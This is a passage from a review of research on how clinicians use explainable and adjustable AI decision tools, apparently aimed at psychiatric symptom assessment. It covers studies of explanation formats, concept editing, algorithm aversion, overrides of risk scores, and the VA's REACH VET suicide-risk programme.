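If explanations don't stop people from following wrong predictions, a tool could withhold the predictions most likely to be wrong. In their 2025 experiment, Jabbour and colleagues tested this by showing half of the clinicians the message "the model defers to you" in place of each wrong prediction. They used the patients' true diagnoses to decide what to hide, and also hid a few correct predictions to make the test more realistic. A real tool would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong.

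Hiding the wrong predictions recovered part of the lost accuracy. It also made clinicians more likely to leave a condition untreated than when they worked without AI, even though they had to tick a box confirming that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". This effect was strongest in clinicians who had never used AI in their practice.

Some clinicians may have taken a lack of output from the AI as a sign that nothing was wrong. If so, a symptom tool that leaves uncertain estimates blank could cause a similar mistake. A clinician who sees no bar for low mood on a chart might conclude that the client's mood is normal, when the tool has only failed to assess it. Instead of a blank space, the clinician needs a prompt to ask about mood.

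### What shuffled contributions do to doctors' decisions

In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested whether clinicians barely read explanations and only feel reassured that one is there. They gave doctors contributions that made no sense.

Eight doctors chose insulin doses for 40 hospital patients, and the researchers compared their choices with those of three specialists. The doctors chose first without AI, then with the AI's recommended dose, and then with both that dose and a list of how much inputs and pairs of inputs contributed to it. At least a week passed between rounds. The average error was 1.14 units of insulin without AI, 1.01 with the dose alone and 0.89 with the explanation. The drop from 1.01 to 0.89 was not statistically significant. Practice could also explain some of that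 drop, since all the doctors saw the same patients in every round and completed the rounds in the same order.

The doctors' confidence rose more clearly, from 7.18 out of 10 without AI to 7.79 with the dose and 8.49 with the explanation. Only the junior doctors were significantly more accurate with the explained advice than without AI, but the senior doctors also became more confident.

For ten cases, He and colleagues then shuffled the contributions so that each appeared beside the wrong input. Experts checked that the shuffled explanations did not happen to describe a rare but real situation. The recommended doses stayed the same, and nobody told the doctors that the explanations were false. The AI's help became less beneficial and in some cases harmful, especially for the junior doctors.

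The doctors evidently read the contributions. Whether the false ones led them to worse doses is less clear, because the researchers' benefit score combines accuracy with confidence. A doctor who noticed that the explanation was nonsense, and therefore became less sure of the advice, could lose points for reacting sensibly. The experiment also had only eight doctors and ten cases, too few to estimate the size of the effect well.

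### Why a list of contributions may not reveal an error

The shuffled explanations contradicted medical knowledge. A doctor knows, for example, that rising blood glucose is not normally a reason to give less insulin, so an explanation that treats it as one looks wrong. Clinicians have fewer chances to catch a mistake this way in a chart of depression symptoms, because all the symptoms on it are accepted signs of depression. A high estimate for any of them looks like a good reason for a high probability of depression, even when the estimate is wrong.

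The written explanations in the melanoma experiment had a related weakness. They were more likely to cite vague criteria that the mole only partly met than to describe features that weren't in the photograph, which they rarely did. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and the explanation was that its two halves did not match. Lay people find that kind of statement hard to reject because it is partly true. Clinicians may have the same difficulty with a symptom such as low energy, which most clients have to some extent.

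A list of contributions also leaves out whatever the model did not consider. One of the wrong recommendations in the antidepressant experiment was venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure, which makes the drug a poor choice. A list of features that favour venlafaxine would not remind the clinician of the heart disease. Of the four kinds of explanation, the prescribing rules, which included reasons against a drug, were associated with the highest scores when the advice was wrong. The differences were too small to rule out chance, but they suggest that a symptom chart could usefully list important things the tool has not assessed, such as suicidal thoughts, past mania and recent events in the client's life.

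Checking all 15 estimates with the client takes time because it means going through the questionnaires again, so a busy clinician will probably check only the largest bars. This is a reasonable way to find symptoms that the tool has overestimated, but it tends to miss those it has underestimated, because their bars may be small or negative.

The layout of an explanation can make it quicker to read without improving the decision. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested four layouts with 22 general practitioners diagnosing lung conditions: a decision tree, a flowchart, a table and highlighted text. The doctors had up to 90 seconds to read each patient's records before they saw the AI's advice. The layout affected how long they took, how much effort they reported and how much they trusted the AI. They trusted highlighted text the most. The layout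 had no significant effect on accuracy, but accuracy was above 95% even with the less reliable version of the AI, which left little room for improvement.

Seeing the chart before the client may make errors harder to notice. Half of the participants in the skin experiments made a decision before they saw the AI's prediction, and the other half saw the prediction first. Among physicians who received written explanations, the share whom Xu and colleagues classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the prediction came first. They recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. The evidence for this recommendation is mixed, because final accuracy was about the same in both orders and the measure of deference has the problem described above.

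The recommendation would still be easy to follow in an experiment, but awkward with a speech tool that clients use before their appointment, because the result is ready before the clinician has met them. A clinic could hide the result until the clinician has recorded a first impression.

### The case for explanations

The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from a study of specialists. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* compared the same 76 dermatologists with and without explanations of the AI's predictions. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles, was 79.9% with predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large, but only 34 dermatologists did better with explanations, while 20 did worse and 22 did the same.

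These explanations used the terms that dermatologists use. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, which reports an earlier experiment with this kind of system, found that the AI's reasons agreed closely with those of dermatologists. A heat map shows which areas of an image influenced the model's output, but the doctor has to work out which features in those areas mattered. A symptom chart is closer to the dermatology system because it names symptoms that clinicians already ask about.

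In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. In several studies, explanations based on concepts or similar cases were associated with better decisions as well as better opinions of the AI. Attributions, such as heat maps, more often improved only the opinions. A symptom tool has features of both, since it uses concepts that clinicians understand but presents them as attributions. Ud Din and colleagues call the evidence methodologically fragile and treat any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias.

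Explanations may also help people judge how much to trust their own decisions. In the skin experiment, physicians' confidence matched their accuracy much better with written explanations than without AI (a correlation of 0.49 versus 0.08), although written explanations raised their accuracy less than any other format did. For a psychiatrist deciding whether to arrange a second assessment, knowing when they might be wrong could be more useful than a few extra correct diagnoses.

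People with less training sometimes benefit too. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* found that lay readers of radiology reports made more accurate decisions when the AI's answers came with explanations. The junior doctors in the insulin study had the most to gain from AI help but were also the most vulnerable to false explanations.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found that an AI's advice greatly improved detection of infections, but that it helped about as much with a plain statement of how well the AI performs as with the contribution of each feature. The 121 participants received the advice with either feature contributions, similar cases, or figures on the AI's general performance. All three groups detected between 60% and 62% of infections, compared with 10% when participants used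 a standard clinical scoring rule.

There are also reasons to explain a prediction besides accuracy. Haag's analysis does not cover learning, speed or confidence, and clinicians need to see a symptom estimate before they can adjust it. These experiments did not let clinicians make corrections, so a small average effect on accuracy does not show whether the display is worthwhile when they use it for that purpose.

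### How far the results apply to psychiatric assessment

McCradden and colleagues' comparison with radiology showed that symptom contributions in psychiatry are harder to check than explanations of images, but the clinician can talk to the client. Xu and colleagues list the lack of medical history and physical examination as a limitation of their experiment, and the clinicians in the antidepressant study had only a short description of each patient. Participants in both studies could not ask questions, whereas the clinician in the carer vignette learned the decisive fact by asking one. Experiments with fixed information may therefore underestimate how often clinicians would catch an error in practice, if they have time to ask questions and do so with an open mind. A clinician who already believes the chart may ask leading questions about sleep and take the answers as confirmation.

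Clinicians in psychiatry also have less chance to learn from their mistakes. A biopsy can show a dermatologist that the AI was wrong about a mole. But if a speech tool wrongly gives someone a high probability of depression, the client may receive treatment and feel better after a few weeks, and the clinician may never discover the error.

The general findings probably apply to psychiatry better than the exact numbers do. People in several fields follow wrong predictions, and so did clinicians in the antidepressant experiment. Haag's small average gain comes from many different tasks, so without direct evidence there is no good reason to expect a large gain from symptom contributions. Physicians in the skin experiment resisted wrong advice, but that result is a poor guide to psychiatry because their task was so hard and because psychiatric clinicians did not show the same resistance when they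 chose drugs.

The antidepressant experiment is only a partial match, since choosing a drug for someone with a known diagnosis is different from deciding whether they have depression. More recent work with mental health staff does not fill this gap. *Receiving Information on Machine Learning‐Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Psychiatric Services* describes a randomised experiment in which basic information about such systems increased psychiatric staff's trust in them, but the experiment did not test whether the staff made better decisions. *SimClinician* (2025) offers a way to study how psychologists might accept an AI's diagnosis, raise or lower its severity, or put off a decision, but it uses simulation, not live participants.

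A direct test would show clinicians recorded interviews with either the condition probability alone or the probability and the symptom contributions behind it. Some of the symptom estimates would have to be wrong in ways that occur in practice. The researchers could then compare the clinicians' conclusions with independent diagnostic interviews, separately for clients the tool had classified correctly and incorrectly.

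## Experiments in which people could change the model's inputs

Researchers can test how a model responds to corrections without involving people, usually by having software replace wrong concepts with right ones and counting how many predictions improve. Some papers call this "human intervention". In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), software added the true class's top-ranked concept to the captions of photographs from the 20 classes a model most often got wrong. Accuracy rose by 12 to 14 percentage points, but the software had to be given the true class to choose the concept. The main test in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) also used each image's correct concept labels to decide what to change.

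Clinicians can't check the model's estimates against known correct answers, so they may overlook a wrong estimate or "correct" a right one. They may also ignore the new prediction. Only a few experiments have had real people make the changes.

### Emails and sparrows

The largest of these experiments is by Bogani and colleagues, who tested 705 people recruited online. Of these, 363 judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, and 342 judged which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. Each participant judged ten items. A concept bottleneck model, which predicts from named features, judged the same items using six features, such as "time pressure" for emails or "striped chest" for birds. The researchers chose the items so that the model was right about eight of the ten. Participants never found out whether their own answers were right.

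Participants worked with one of four levels of support:

| What participants saw | Correct answers, emails | Correct answers, birds |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 76% | 73% |
| The model's label | 81% | 79% |
| The label and the six features | 83% | 82% |
| The label and six features they could edit | 83% | 83% |

People who could edit the features were not significantly more accurate than people who saw only the label, in either task. The last two rows differ only in whether people could edit the features, and their results are almost identical. Seeing the features may have helped a little. When the model misclassified an email, people who saw its features but couldn't edit them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label.

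Participants changed wrong features more often than right ones, at 22% against 9% for emails and 33% against 5% for birds. They still left two thirds of the wrong bird features uncorrected. About a third of the people who could edit never changed anything, although the most accurate participants could win a £5 bonus.

When Bogani and colleagues excluded people who never edited the features, accuracy in the bird task rose to 86%, compared with 79% with the label alone. That difference was barely statistically significant, and the editors were not significantly more accurate than people who saw the same features but couldn't change them.

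The 86% also comes from people who chose to edit, and they may have been more careful to begin with. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that it explains the whole result, because leaving out the non-editors did not produce a comparable improvement in the email task. That argument looks weaker given the figures in their supplement, where the improvement for emails is not much smaller than the one for birds. Leaving out the non-editors raised the group's odds of a correct answer from 1.65 to 2.04 times those of people without AI for emails, and from 1.98 to 2.69 times for birds.

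Comparing individual judgements gives better evidence for editing. Participants were right about 88% of the birds whose features they edited and 79% of the others, and the difference remained when the analysis included only people who edited at least once. But people may edit when they have looked closely at a picture, and looking closely would improve their judgements even without editing.

Editing did not fully protect people from the model's mistakes. When the model got a bird wrong, people who could edit were right 60% of the time, or 65% if those who did not edit are excluded. The published averages imply that people without AI got roughly 69% of these birds right. These differences are not statistically significant, but there is no sign that editing made people more accurate than they would have been without AI.

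### When editing could have helped

Bogani and colleagues use their results to suggest three conditions for a benefit: users should be unsure of the answer, the features should be objective and easy to recognise, and users should interact with the model. These conditions are sensible, but the experiments can't separate their effects, because the bird task was both less familiar and more objective than the email task, and nobody was randomly assigned to edit.

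The two models also differed in how much corrections could improve their accuracy. The researchers had picked six features that differ between the two sparrows, so a correct list identifies the species. When they supplied the correct features for 59 test photographs, the model classified all 59 correctly. For 1,000 test emails, the model reached 93% accuracy with correct features and 92.3% with its own estimates, so even perfect editing would have helped very little on average. This difference could explain why editing seemed more useful for birds, regardless of what the participants knew about either subject.

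The experiment also suggests that letting people edit features has a benefit that overall accuracy doesn't capture. In the bird task, people who saw a wrong feature but couldn't change it tended to reject the model's label more often, even when the label was correct. People who could edit did not show this tendency. The analysis was exploratory and the effect small, but something similar could easily happen in a clinic. A clinician who finds that the sleep estimate is wrong might dismiss the whole result, but might still consider the rest if they could correct the estimate.

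### Dermatologists with sliders

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested 12 clinicians with expertise in dermatology. Each clinician looked at ten photographs and decided whether each one showed melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model estimated 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and correctly diagnosed 70% of the photographs. Every clinician could move a slider for each concept and see whether the model's diagnosis changed.

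Seven of the 12 clinicians made 93 changes in total, and two of them made almost 60 of these. Only 14 changes altered the model's diagnosis. About half looked like corrections. The rest looked more like experiments, in which the clinician tried an intermediate value or moved the same slider several times to see what it did. Experimenting is a reasonable way to learn a tool, but in a patient's record these changes would be hard to tell apart from clinical judgements.

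In the 32 assessments where clinicians moved a slider, their diagnosis matched the model's final diagnosis 66% of the time, the same rate as for its original diagnosis. Their diagnosis matched at least one of the model's diagnoses 78% of the time, and Furby and colleagues interpret the increase from 66% to 78% as greater trust. But there were only two possible diagnoses, so once a change had flipped the model's answer, the clinician was bound to agree with one of the two.

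Accuracy was also about the same, at 78.6% for clinicians who used the sliders and 78.0% for those who didn't. The changes generally brought the concept values closer to dermatologists' annotations, but the model's diagnoses did not become more accurate. Furby and colleagues suspect that the model weighted the concepts differently than clinicians would. If so, a clinician could correct a symptom estimate and get a less accurate probability.

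The study had no clinicians working without AI, none who saw only the diagnosis, and none who saw the concepts without sliders. The clinicians' overall accuracy of 78% was higher than the model's, but they might have done as well or better without any help. With only 12 people, the study could also have missed a fairly large effect.

In a second experiment with more comparison groups, Furby and colleagues had 104 people play blackjack with advice from a model. People who saw the model's concepts played more accurately than people who saw only its suggested move. Using the sliders brought no significant further gain. This is weak evidence because each group had only 13 people, but like the results of Bogani and colleagues, it suggests that most of any benefit comes from seeing the concepts.

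### Why people accept a tool they can change

Even if adjustments don't improve accuracy, they might make clinicians more willing to use a good tool. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) cites a 2009 survey in which only 31% of 183 clinical psychologists used algorithms to make clinical predictions.

Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to predict high school students' percentile ranks on a maths test. Participants knew that a statistical model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. They could earn a bonus for accuracy, and most had to choose between the model's predictions and their own.

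In the first study, with 288 people, 32% chose the model when they couldn't change its predictions, and 76% chose it when they could move each prediction by up to 10 percentiles. The second study, with 816 people, varied the size of the permitted change and found that it made little difference as long as people could change something. When they couldn't change anything, 47% chose the model, compared with 71% when they could change a prediction by up to 10 or 5 percentiles and 68% when they could change it by only 2.

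A third study, with 818 people, had two rounds, and participants learned how well they had done before choosing a method for the second. In that round, people who used their own predictions were off by 24.5 percentiles on average. Those who could change the model's predictions freely were off by 20.3, and those who could change them by at most 10 percentiles were off by 17.9. People who used the model's predictions unchanged were off by 18.2, not significantly different from the group limited to small changes. Allowing small changes helped because it led people to stop relying on their own, less accurate predictions, though the changes themselves did little to improve accuracy.

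This is only an advantage if the tool is better than the person using it, and nobody has shown that thymia's system assesses depression better than a clinician who has talked to the client. If it doesn't, an adjustable display could make clinicians trust the system more than they should. The results for 2 percentiles are also a warning to buyers that clinicians might welcome an "isolate" button that barely changes the probability, so their satisfaction would not show that they had meaningful control.

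Dietvorst and colleagues repeated the main result with a different forecasting task. In another study, they replaced the model with a person who had done the task before. The option to make small changes raised the share of people who chose that person's predictions from 21% to 41%, and the share who chose the model's from 46% to 69%, so the effect isn't specific to algorithms. Reluctance to use algorithms also isn't universal. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) argue in *Algorithm appreciation* that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement.

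None of these participants were chosen for their professional expertise, and they changed the model's final answer, a limited form of override. Adjusting a symptom estimate might affect trust differently, because it draws attention to the tool's mistakes. In the third study, people who had been able to change the model's predictions later thought more highly of the model relative to themselves. But in the experiments by Bogani and colleagues, people who edited features were less convinced that the model could outperform a novice, compared with people who saw only the label.

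### When a good story makes a symptom seem normal

In the carer vignette, the clinician isolates the sleep symptom after hearing a convincing explanation for it. This is a further problem because explanations can make symptoms seem healthier than they are.

The psychologist Paul Meehl described this tendency in 1973. *Causal explanations affect judgments of the need for psychological treatment* recounts one of his examples. A psychologist argued that a man's homicide would become understandable, and so more normal, if one knew every detail of the case, down to how his wife had spoken to him that morning. Meehl objected that an explanation doesn't change how normal the behaviour is.

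Ahn, Novick and Kim (2003), in *Understanding behavior makes it more normal*, had undergraduates read descriptions of ten people, each with three characteristics from the American diagnostic manual, such as frequent insomnia. The students judged people as more normal when a life event explained the characteristics.

Later results suggest that clinicians show this tendency too, but that it may not be universal. When 77 practising clinical psychologists judged invented people who had been through traumatic or mildly distressing events, they rated behaviour as more abnormal the less it fitted the event. *Does Understanding Behavior Make It Seem Normal?* reports that, among 51 European Australians and 51 Singaporeans, understanding behaviour made it seem more normal only to the Australians. For the Singaporeans, understanding made abnormal behaviour more stigmatising.

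Clinicians are sometimes right to take an explanation into account, since some circumstances would keep almost anyone awake. But they can't tell from a convincing story how often people in the same situation sleep this badly without being depressed. Suppose that, among carers who get up once a night, 85% of those with depression and 50% of those without it sleep badly. In the invented clinic, poor sleep would then still raise the probability of depression to 59%. Isolating it would give 46% and discard that evidence.

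The errors may also mostly go in one direction. A clinician who sees a large bar for poor sleep has a reason to look for a cause. Few people would look for a cause of good sleep, although a client with depression might sleep well because of a sedating medicine. If clinicians mainly explain away the symptoms they find, their adjustments will lower the probability more often than they raise it. A clinic could check for this by counting adjustments in each direction and comparing the results with later diagnoses.

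### From feathers to symptoms

A striped chest is visible in a photograph, but a rating of how severe someone's sleep problems are depends on what they remember, how they interpret the question and what they are willing to say. Bogani and colleagues' study gives some idea of how much this kind of difference affects agreement. Two of the researchers labelled the features independently and agreed on 90% of the labels for birds, but only 74% for emails. Psychiatric symptoms can be easier to agree on than the tone of an email, since trained raters can score structured interviews very consistently, but a clinician adjusting a slider after an ordinary conversation has less information to base the rating on.

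Symptoms are also weaker evidence for a diagnosis than features were for a species in the bird task, where the correct features determined the species. In the invented clinic, 30% of people without depression sleep badly too, so even a perfect sleep estimate would leave a lot of doubt about whether someone has depression. Correcting symptom estimates should therefore improve diagnoses less than correcting features improved the bird model's labels.

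None of these experiments tested isolation either. Participants in the sparrow experiment could only mark a feature as present or absent, and the model counted an absent feature as evidence for the other species.

However, unlike clinicians, the participants couldn't ask questions. They looked at the same photograph or email as the model, so they could only notice something it had missed. Furby and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people edited a recommendation system's list of their interests, and its recommendations became 20% to 47% more accurate. Those users knew more about their interests than the list contained. In another study they describe, people could choose which parts of a photograph a model should focus on, and did no better than people who saw fixed predictions (72.7% against 73.6%). The two studies differ in many ways, but they fit the idea that adjustments help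 when the user has new information.

A symptom tool might do better in a clinic than the sparrow results suggest, because a conversation with the patient can reveal that an estimate is wrong. It might also do worse, because the clinician can use something the patient says to explain away a correct estimate.

### The missing trial

None of these experiments gave mental health clinicians adjustable symptom estimates and compared their conclusions with an independent diagnosis. A trial that did so would need four groups of assessments:

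- the clinician works without the tool
- the clinician sees only the condition probability
- the clinician also sees the symptom contributions, but can't change them
- the clinician sees the same display and can correct or isolate symptoms

The difference between the last two groups would show what adjustment adds. The other groups would show whether the tool is useful, and how much of its effect comes from the probability and how much from the display. Researchers should analyse everyone in the group they were assigned to, including clinicians who never move a slider. Otherwise the study would have the same self-selection problem as the sparrow experiment.

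The clinicians would have to talk to real clients, because the reason for an adjustment usually comes from outside the tool. Afterwards, another interviewer who knew neither the tool's result nor the clinician's conclusion would conduct a structured diagnostic interview. The sample should include enough people who have a plausible explanation other than depression for a symptom, some with depression and some without, to show whether clinicians can tell the two groups apart.

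The main outcome would be the accuracy of the clinician's conclusion, reported separately for clients the tool had classified correctly and those it had classified incorrectly. The researchers should also check whether the recalculated probability was better than the original, because clinicians could reach better conclusions while making the tool's probability worse, or the reverse. A record of every change, with its direction and the clinician's reason, would help explain either result.

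If clinicians in such a trial reached the right conclusion 75% of the time with the fixed display and 80% with the adjustable one, the researchers would need about 1,100 assessments in each of those two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need more if each clinician assessed many clients, because the same clinician's judgements tend to be similar.

A smaller experiment with recorded interviews and deliberately wrong estimates, like the one suggested for testing explanations, could come first. Some clinicians would get a working control, and others would get one that hardly affects the estimated probability. If both groups were equally satisfied and confident, neither satisfaction nor confidence would be a good measure of oversight.

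## Evidence from practice, interviews and surveys

Researchers compared clinicians' judgements with statistical formulas long before anyone built a tool with adjustable symptom estimates. Those comparisons are relevant because a clinician who adjusts an estimate replaces part of a calculation with their own judgement.

### Clinicians against formulas

Paul Meehl started the line of research comparing clinicians' predictions with those of formulas. *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed about 20 studies in which both predicted the same outcomes, such as success in training or recovery from psychosis. The clinicians clearly did better in at most one study.

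*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies comparing clinicians' predictions with those of formulas. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and clinicians in 6% to 16%, with little difference in the rest. The clinicians' experience didn't change the pattern. Clinicians did worse relative to formulas when they had information from an interview. This is a problem for the carer vignette, where the clinician learns about the unwell dependent in an interview.

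Given these results, a clinician's change to a well-tested calculation needs evidence in its favour, even when the reason for it sounds good. The results don't show that any particular tool beats any particular clinician, and a formula also has to suit the people it is used on.

Meehl allowed for exceptions. Suppose a formula gives a 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and you then learn that the professor has just broken a leg. Ignoring the formula is then justified, because a broken leg is too rare for any formula to include, is easy to verify, and almost settles the question.

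A clinician who isolates the sleep symptom because the client is a carer is claiming to have found a "broken leg", a fact that justifies overriding the statistical prediction. The caring may be just as easy to verify as a broken leg, but it is a much weaker reason for an exception, since a carer can also be depressed. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989), in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, warned that clinicians who are free to make exceptions find too many, so that more of their changes are wrong than right.

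Jack Sawyer's *Measurement and Prediction, Clinical and Statistical* (1966) distinguished collecting information from combining it, which the earlier debate had treated together. Clinicians' observations could improve a prediction, but a formula usually combined them better than the clinicians did. This gives some support to symptom-based tools in which a clinician can supply a better sleep rating and the software combines the ratings. It gives less support to letting clinicians isolate a symptom, because that changes how the evidence is combined.

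### What happens when professionals override a score

The most direct records of overrides come from criminal justice. An assessor adds up scores for a list of risk factors and may then move the person to a higher or lower risk category. Hanson and Morton-Bourgon (2009), in *The Accuracy of Recidivism Risk Assessments for Sexual Offenders*, found three studies that compared predictions before and after such changes, and in all three the changes made the predictions less accurate. Three studies are few, and assessors in this field have strong reasons to err on the side of caution, which psychiatrists deciding about depression may not share.

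Overrides have to be quite selective to help. Suppose a tool classifies 75 of 100 clients correctly and the clinician reverses 20 of its results. If the clinician picks those 20 at random, about 5 will be errors and 15 will be correct, so accuracy falls to 65%. The clinician would have to include 10 errors among the 20, twice as many as expected by chance, just to keep accuracy at 75%.

The usual reply is that professionals know things the score leaves out, and some evidence suggests that they use this knowledge well. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a software fault had miscalculated some of the inputs to a risk score. Call workers were less likely to follow the score when the one shown was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They could compare the score with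 the call and the family's records.

In the hotline study, the inputs were wrong and the workers had other information about the same family. A clinician who finds that a client sleeps well, despite a high estimate for sleep problems, is in a similar position. The carer vignette is different because the estimate is right and the clinician disputes what it means. That case is closer to the criminal justice overrides, which have a worse record.

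A clinic could find out which kinds of adjustment help by recording them and checking them against later diagnoses. The largest suicide prediction programme in mental health care keeps much data on what its clinicians do, but it does not keep data that would allow this comparison.

### What clinicians see in REACH VET

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment (REACH VET) programme. Each month a model scans the health records of patients at every VA facility and lists the 0.1% with the highest predicted risk of suicide. The original model used 61 variables. According to Government Executive's *Inside VA’s yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025), these included recent suicide attempts, certain medications, recent emergency visits, and diagnoses such as depression and bipolar disorder.

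*Veteran Suicide* (2022), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes what staff must do. A coordinator opens the list on a dashboard, finds a suitable provider for each veteran, notifies the provider and records the notification. The provider reviews the veteran's care, contacts the veteran to discuss further help, and writes a note in the health record. At the seven facilities GAO looked at, the lists for June 2021 had between 16 and 46 names.

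REACH VET shows providers something like contributions, because the VA decided to tell them which clinical variables in a patient's record were adding to the risk. These variables are mostly recorded events, treatments and diagnoses, not estimates of current symptoms. None of the steps GAO lists lets a provider correct a variable or recalculate the risk. A provider who disagrees with the model can decide that the veteran's care needs no change, but the veteran stays on the list.

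One case from the GAO report shows what an "isolate" button might have removed. An official said the model had identified newly diagnosed cancer patients because they had spent so much time in hospital. Since the hospital stays had an obvious medical reason, a provider could easily have decided that they were irrelevant to suicide risk. But the official thought the programme could help these veterans most, because they were coming in for medical treatment and had no contact with mental health staff.

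The programme logs a lot. Staff fill in standard note templates, and the dashboard draws on the notes to track whether they have completed each step. McCarthy, in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, a VA slide presentation, shows how these figures changed:

| Step | March 2017 | December 2018 | September 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider acknowledged the notice | 51% | 91% | 99% |
| Provider reviewed the veteran's care | 46% | 88% | 99% |
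| Provider tried to contact the veteran | 43% | 86% | 99% |
| Attempts that reached the veteran | 74% | 71% | 89% |

These are impressive completion rates for a national programme, but they measure whether staff did the task, not whether they thought the model was right. Templates also don't capture everything. In one VA health care system's first 313 cases, only 22 notes recorded that the provider had told the veteran about being at high statistical risk. Providers may have had the conversation without recording it, or they may have thought it unwise, and the notes don't show which.

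It is also unclear how much the list adds to what clinicians already know. GAO found that 76% of the 98,814 veterans identified between February 2017 and June 2021 had no earlier high-risk flag in their records. Yet officials at all seven facilities said they already knew most of the veterans on their lists. These findings can both be true, since a clinician may know a patient well without having flagged them. About 72% of identifications were of veterans the model had identified before, and more than 1,400 veterans were identified over 20 times. Some coordinators told Government Executive that large caseloads and small teams made it difficult to follow up with veterans who didn't respond.

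### Whether REACH VET works

McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, studied 173,313 veterans. A simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the programme's effect, because high-risk patients tend to improve after a crisis even without intervention. The researchers therefore compared the change in veterans on the programme's list with the change in those just below its cut-off, and then compared that difference with the same difference in 2014 and 2015, before the programme existed.

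On this measure, veterans on the list became about 5 percentage points less likely to have a documented suicide attempt in the following six months. Among those with no recent safety plan (a written plan for coping with a crisis), the chance of getting one rose by about 8 points. They also missed slightly fewer appointments and had fewer psychiatric admissions. The estimate for suicide attempts is less certain because the reduction was only 2 points before the researchers adjusted for age and sex, and some differences in trend between the groups remained.

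Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, followed a larger group for up to two years and found no sign of an effect on deaths. The suicide rate after two years was 0.92 times the rate expected without the programme (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 1.24), which is consistent with either a worthwhile benefit or a real harm. They calculate that they would need about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10% difference over one year.

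Neither evaluation separates the effect of the model from the effects of the phone calls, care reviews and safety plans that follow it, so neither can show whether seeing the variables behind a patient's risk helped providers.

The model also misses most suicides, which no display could fix. McCarthy and colleagues report that people in the top 0.1% died by suicide at 30 times the rate of VA patients overall. But because that group is only one patient in a thousand, it accounts for only about 3% of suicides. Ronald Kessler, the Harvard researcher who refined the model, gives a figure of 2% to 3%. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET* puts the share of suicides that the model misses at 98.1%.

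Asking patients directly also misses many who later die by suicide. In the VA's data, 72% of patients who died by suicide had screened negative for suicidal thoughts on the ninth item of the PHQ-9. Clinicians who have to ask about suicidal thoughts themselves, as they would with thymia's system, should therefore take only limited reassurance from a "no".

Clinicians' own risk ratings have some predictive value. According to *Suicide Risk Evaluations and Suicide in the Veterans Health Administration*, patients whom VA clinicians rated at high chronic risk had, over the following year, 1.74 times the suicide risk of those rated at low risk, after adjustment for other factors. Only a few of the things clinicians assessed were associated with later suicide, mainly suicidal thoughts, access to firearms and preparations for an attempt. The study suggests adding the clinicians' answers to prediction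 models, which fits Sawyer's division of labour, where the clinician makes the observations and a formula combines them.

In June 2025, the VA switched to a new model, REACH VET 2.0. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* describes it as an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several models, with 650 predictors and data from more than 7 million veterans. It finds more of the people at risk than the old model did, but each variable's contribution is harder to show. The old model was a form of logistic regression, in which a contribution is a term in the sum. For an ensemble, someone has to choose a method for calculating contributions, and 650 of them won't fit on a screen. The death figures from Dent and colleagues end in 2021, so they don't cover the new model.

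The new version includes military sexual trauma and violence by a partner. It followed a report by the Fuller Project, a news organisation, that the old model gave more weight to being a white man than to factors that mainly affect women. Visible weights were useful here to outsiders who wanted the model changed for everyone. This kind of oversight is probably easier than correcting one patient's result, because critics can look for a pattern across thousands of people.

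### An alert in Tennessee and triage in England

REACH VET assigns staff to make sure someone acts on the list. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when a model only informs the clinician. At three neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, a model used health records to identify patients the doctor should ask about suicide. The researchers randomly assigned 596 visits to either a pop-up alert that interrupted the doctor or a passive display in the patient's chart.

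Doctors decided to screen the patient in 42% of the visits with a pop-up and 4% of those with the passive display. Neurologists aren't used to asking about suicide, so mental health clinicians might pay more attention to a passive display. Still, a chart of symptom contributions is also passive, and the clinician has to open it, read it and decide that something needs checking. Interruptions work better, but clinicians who see too many alerts learn to dismiss them. The trial measured whether doctors screened, and it doesn't show whether screening prevented harm.

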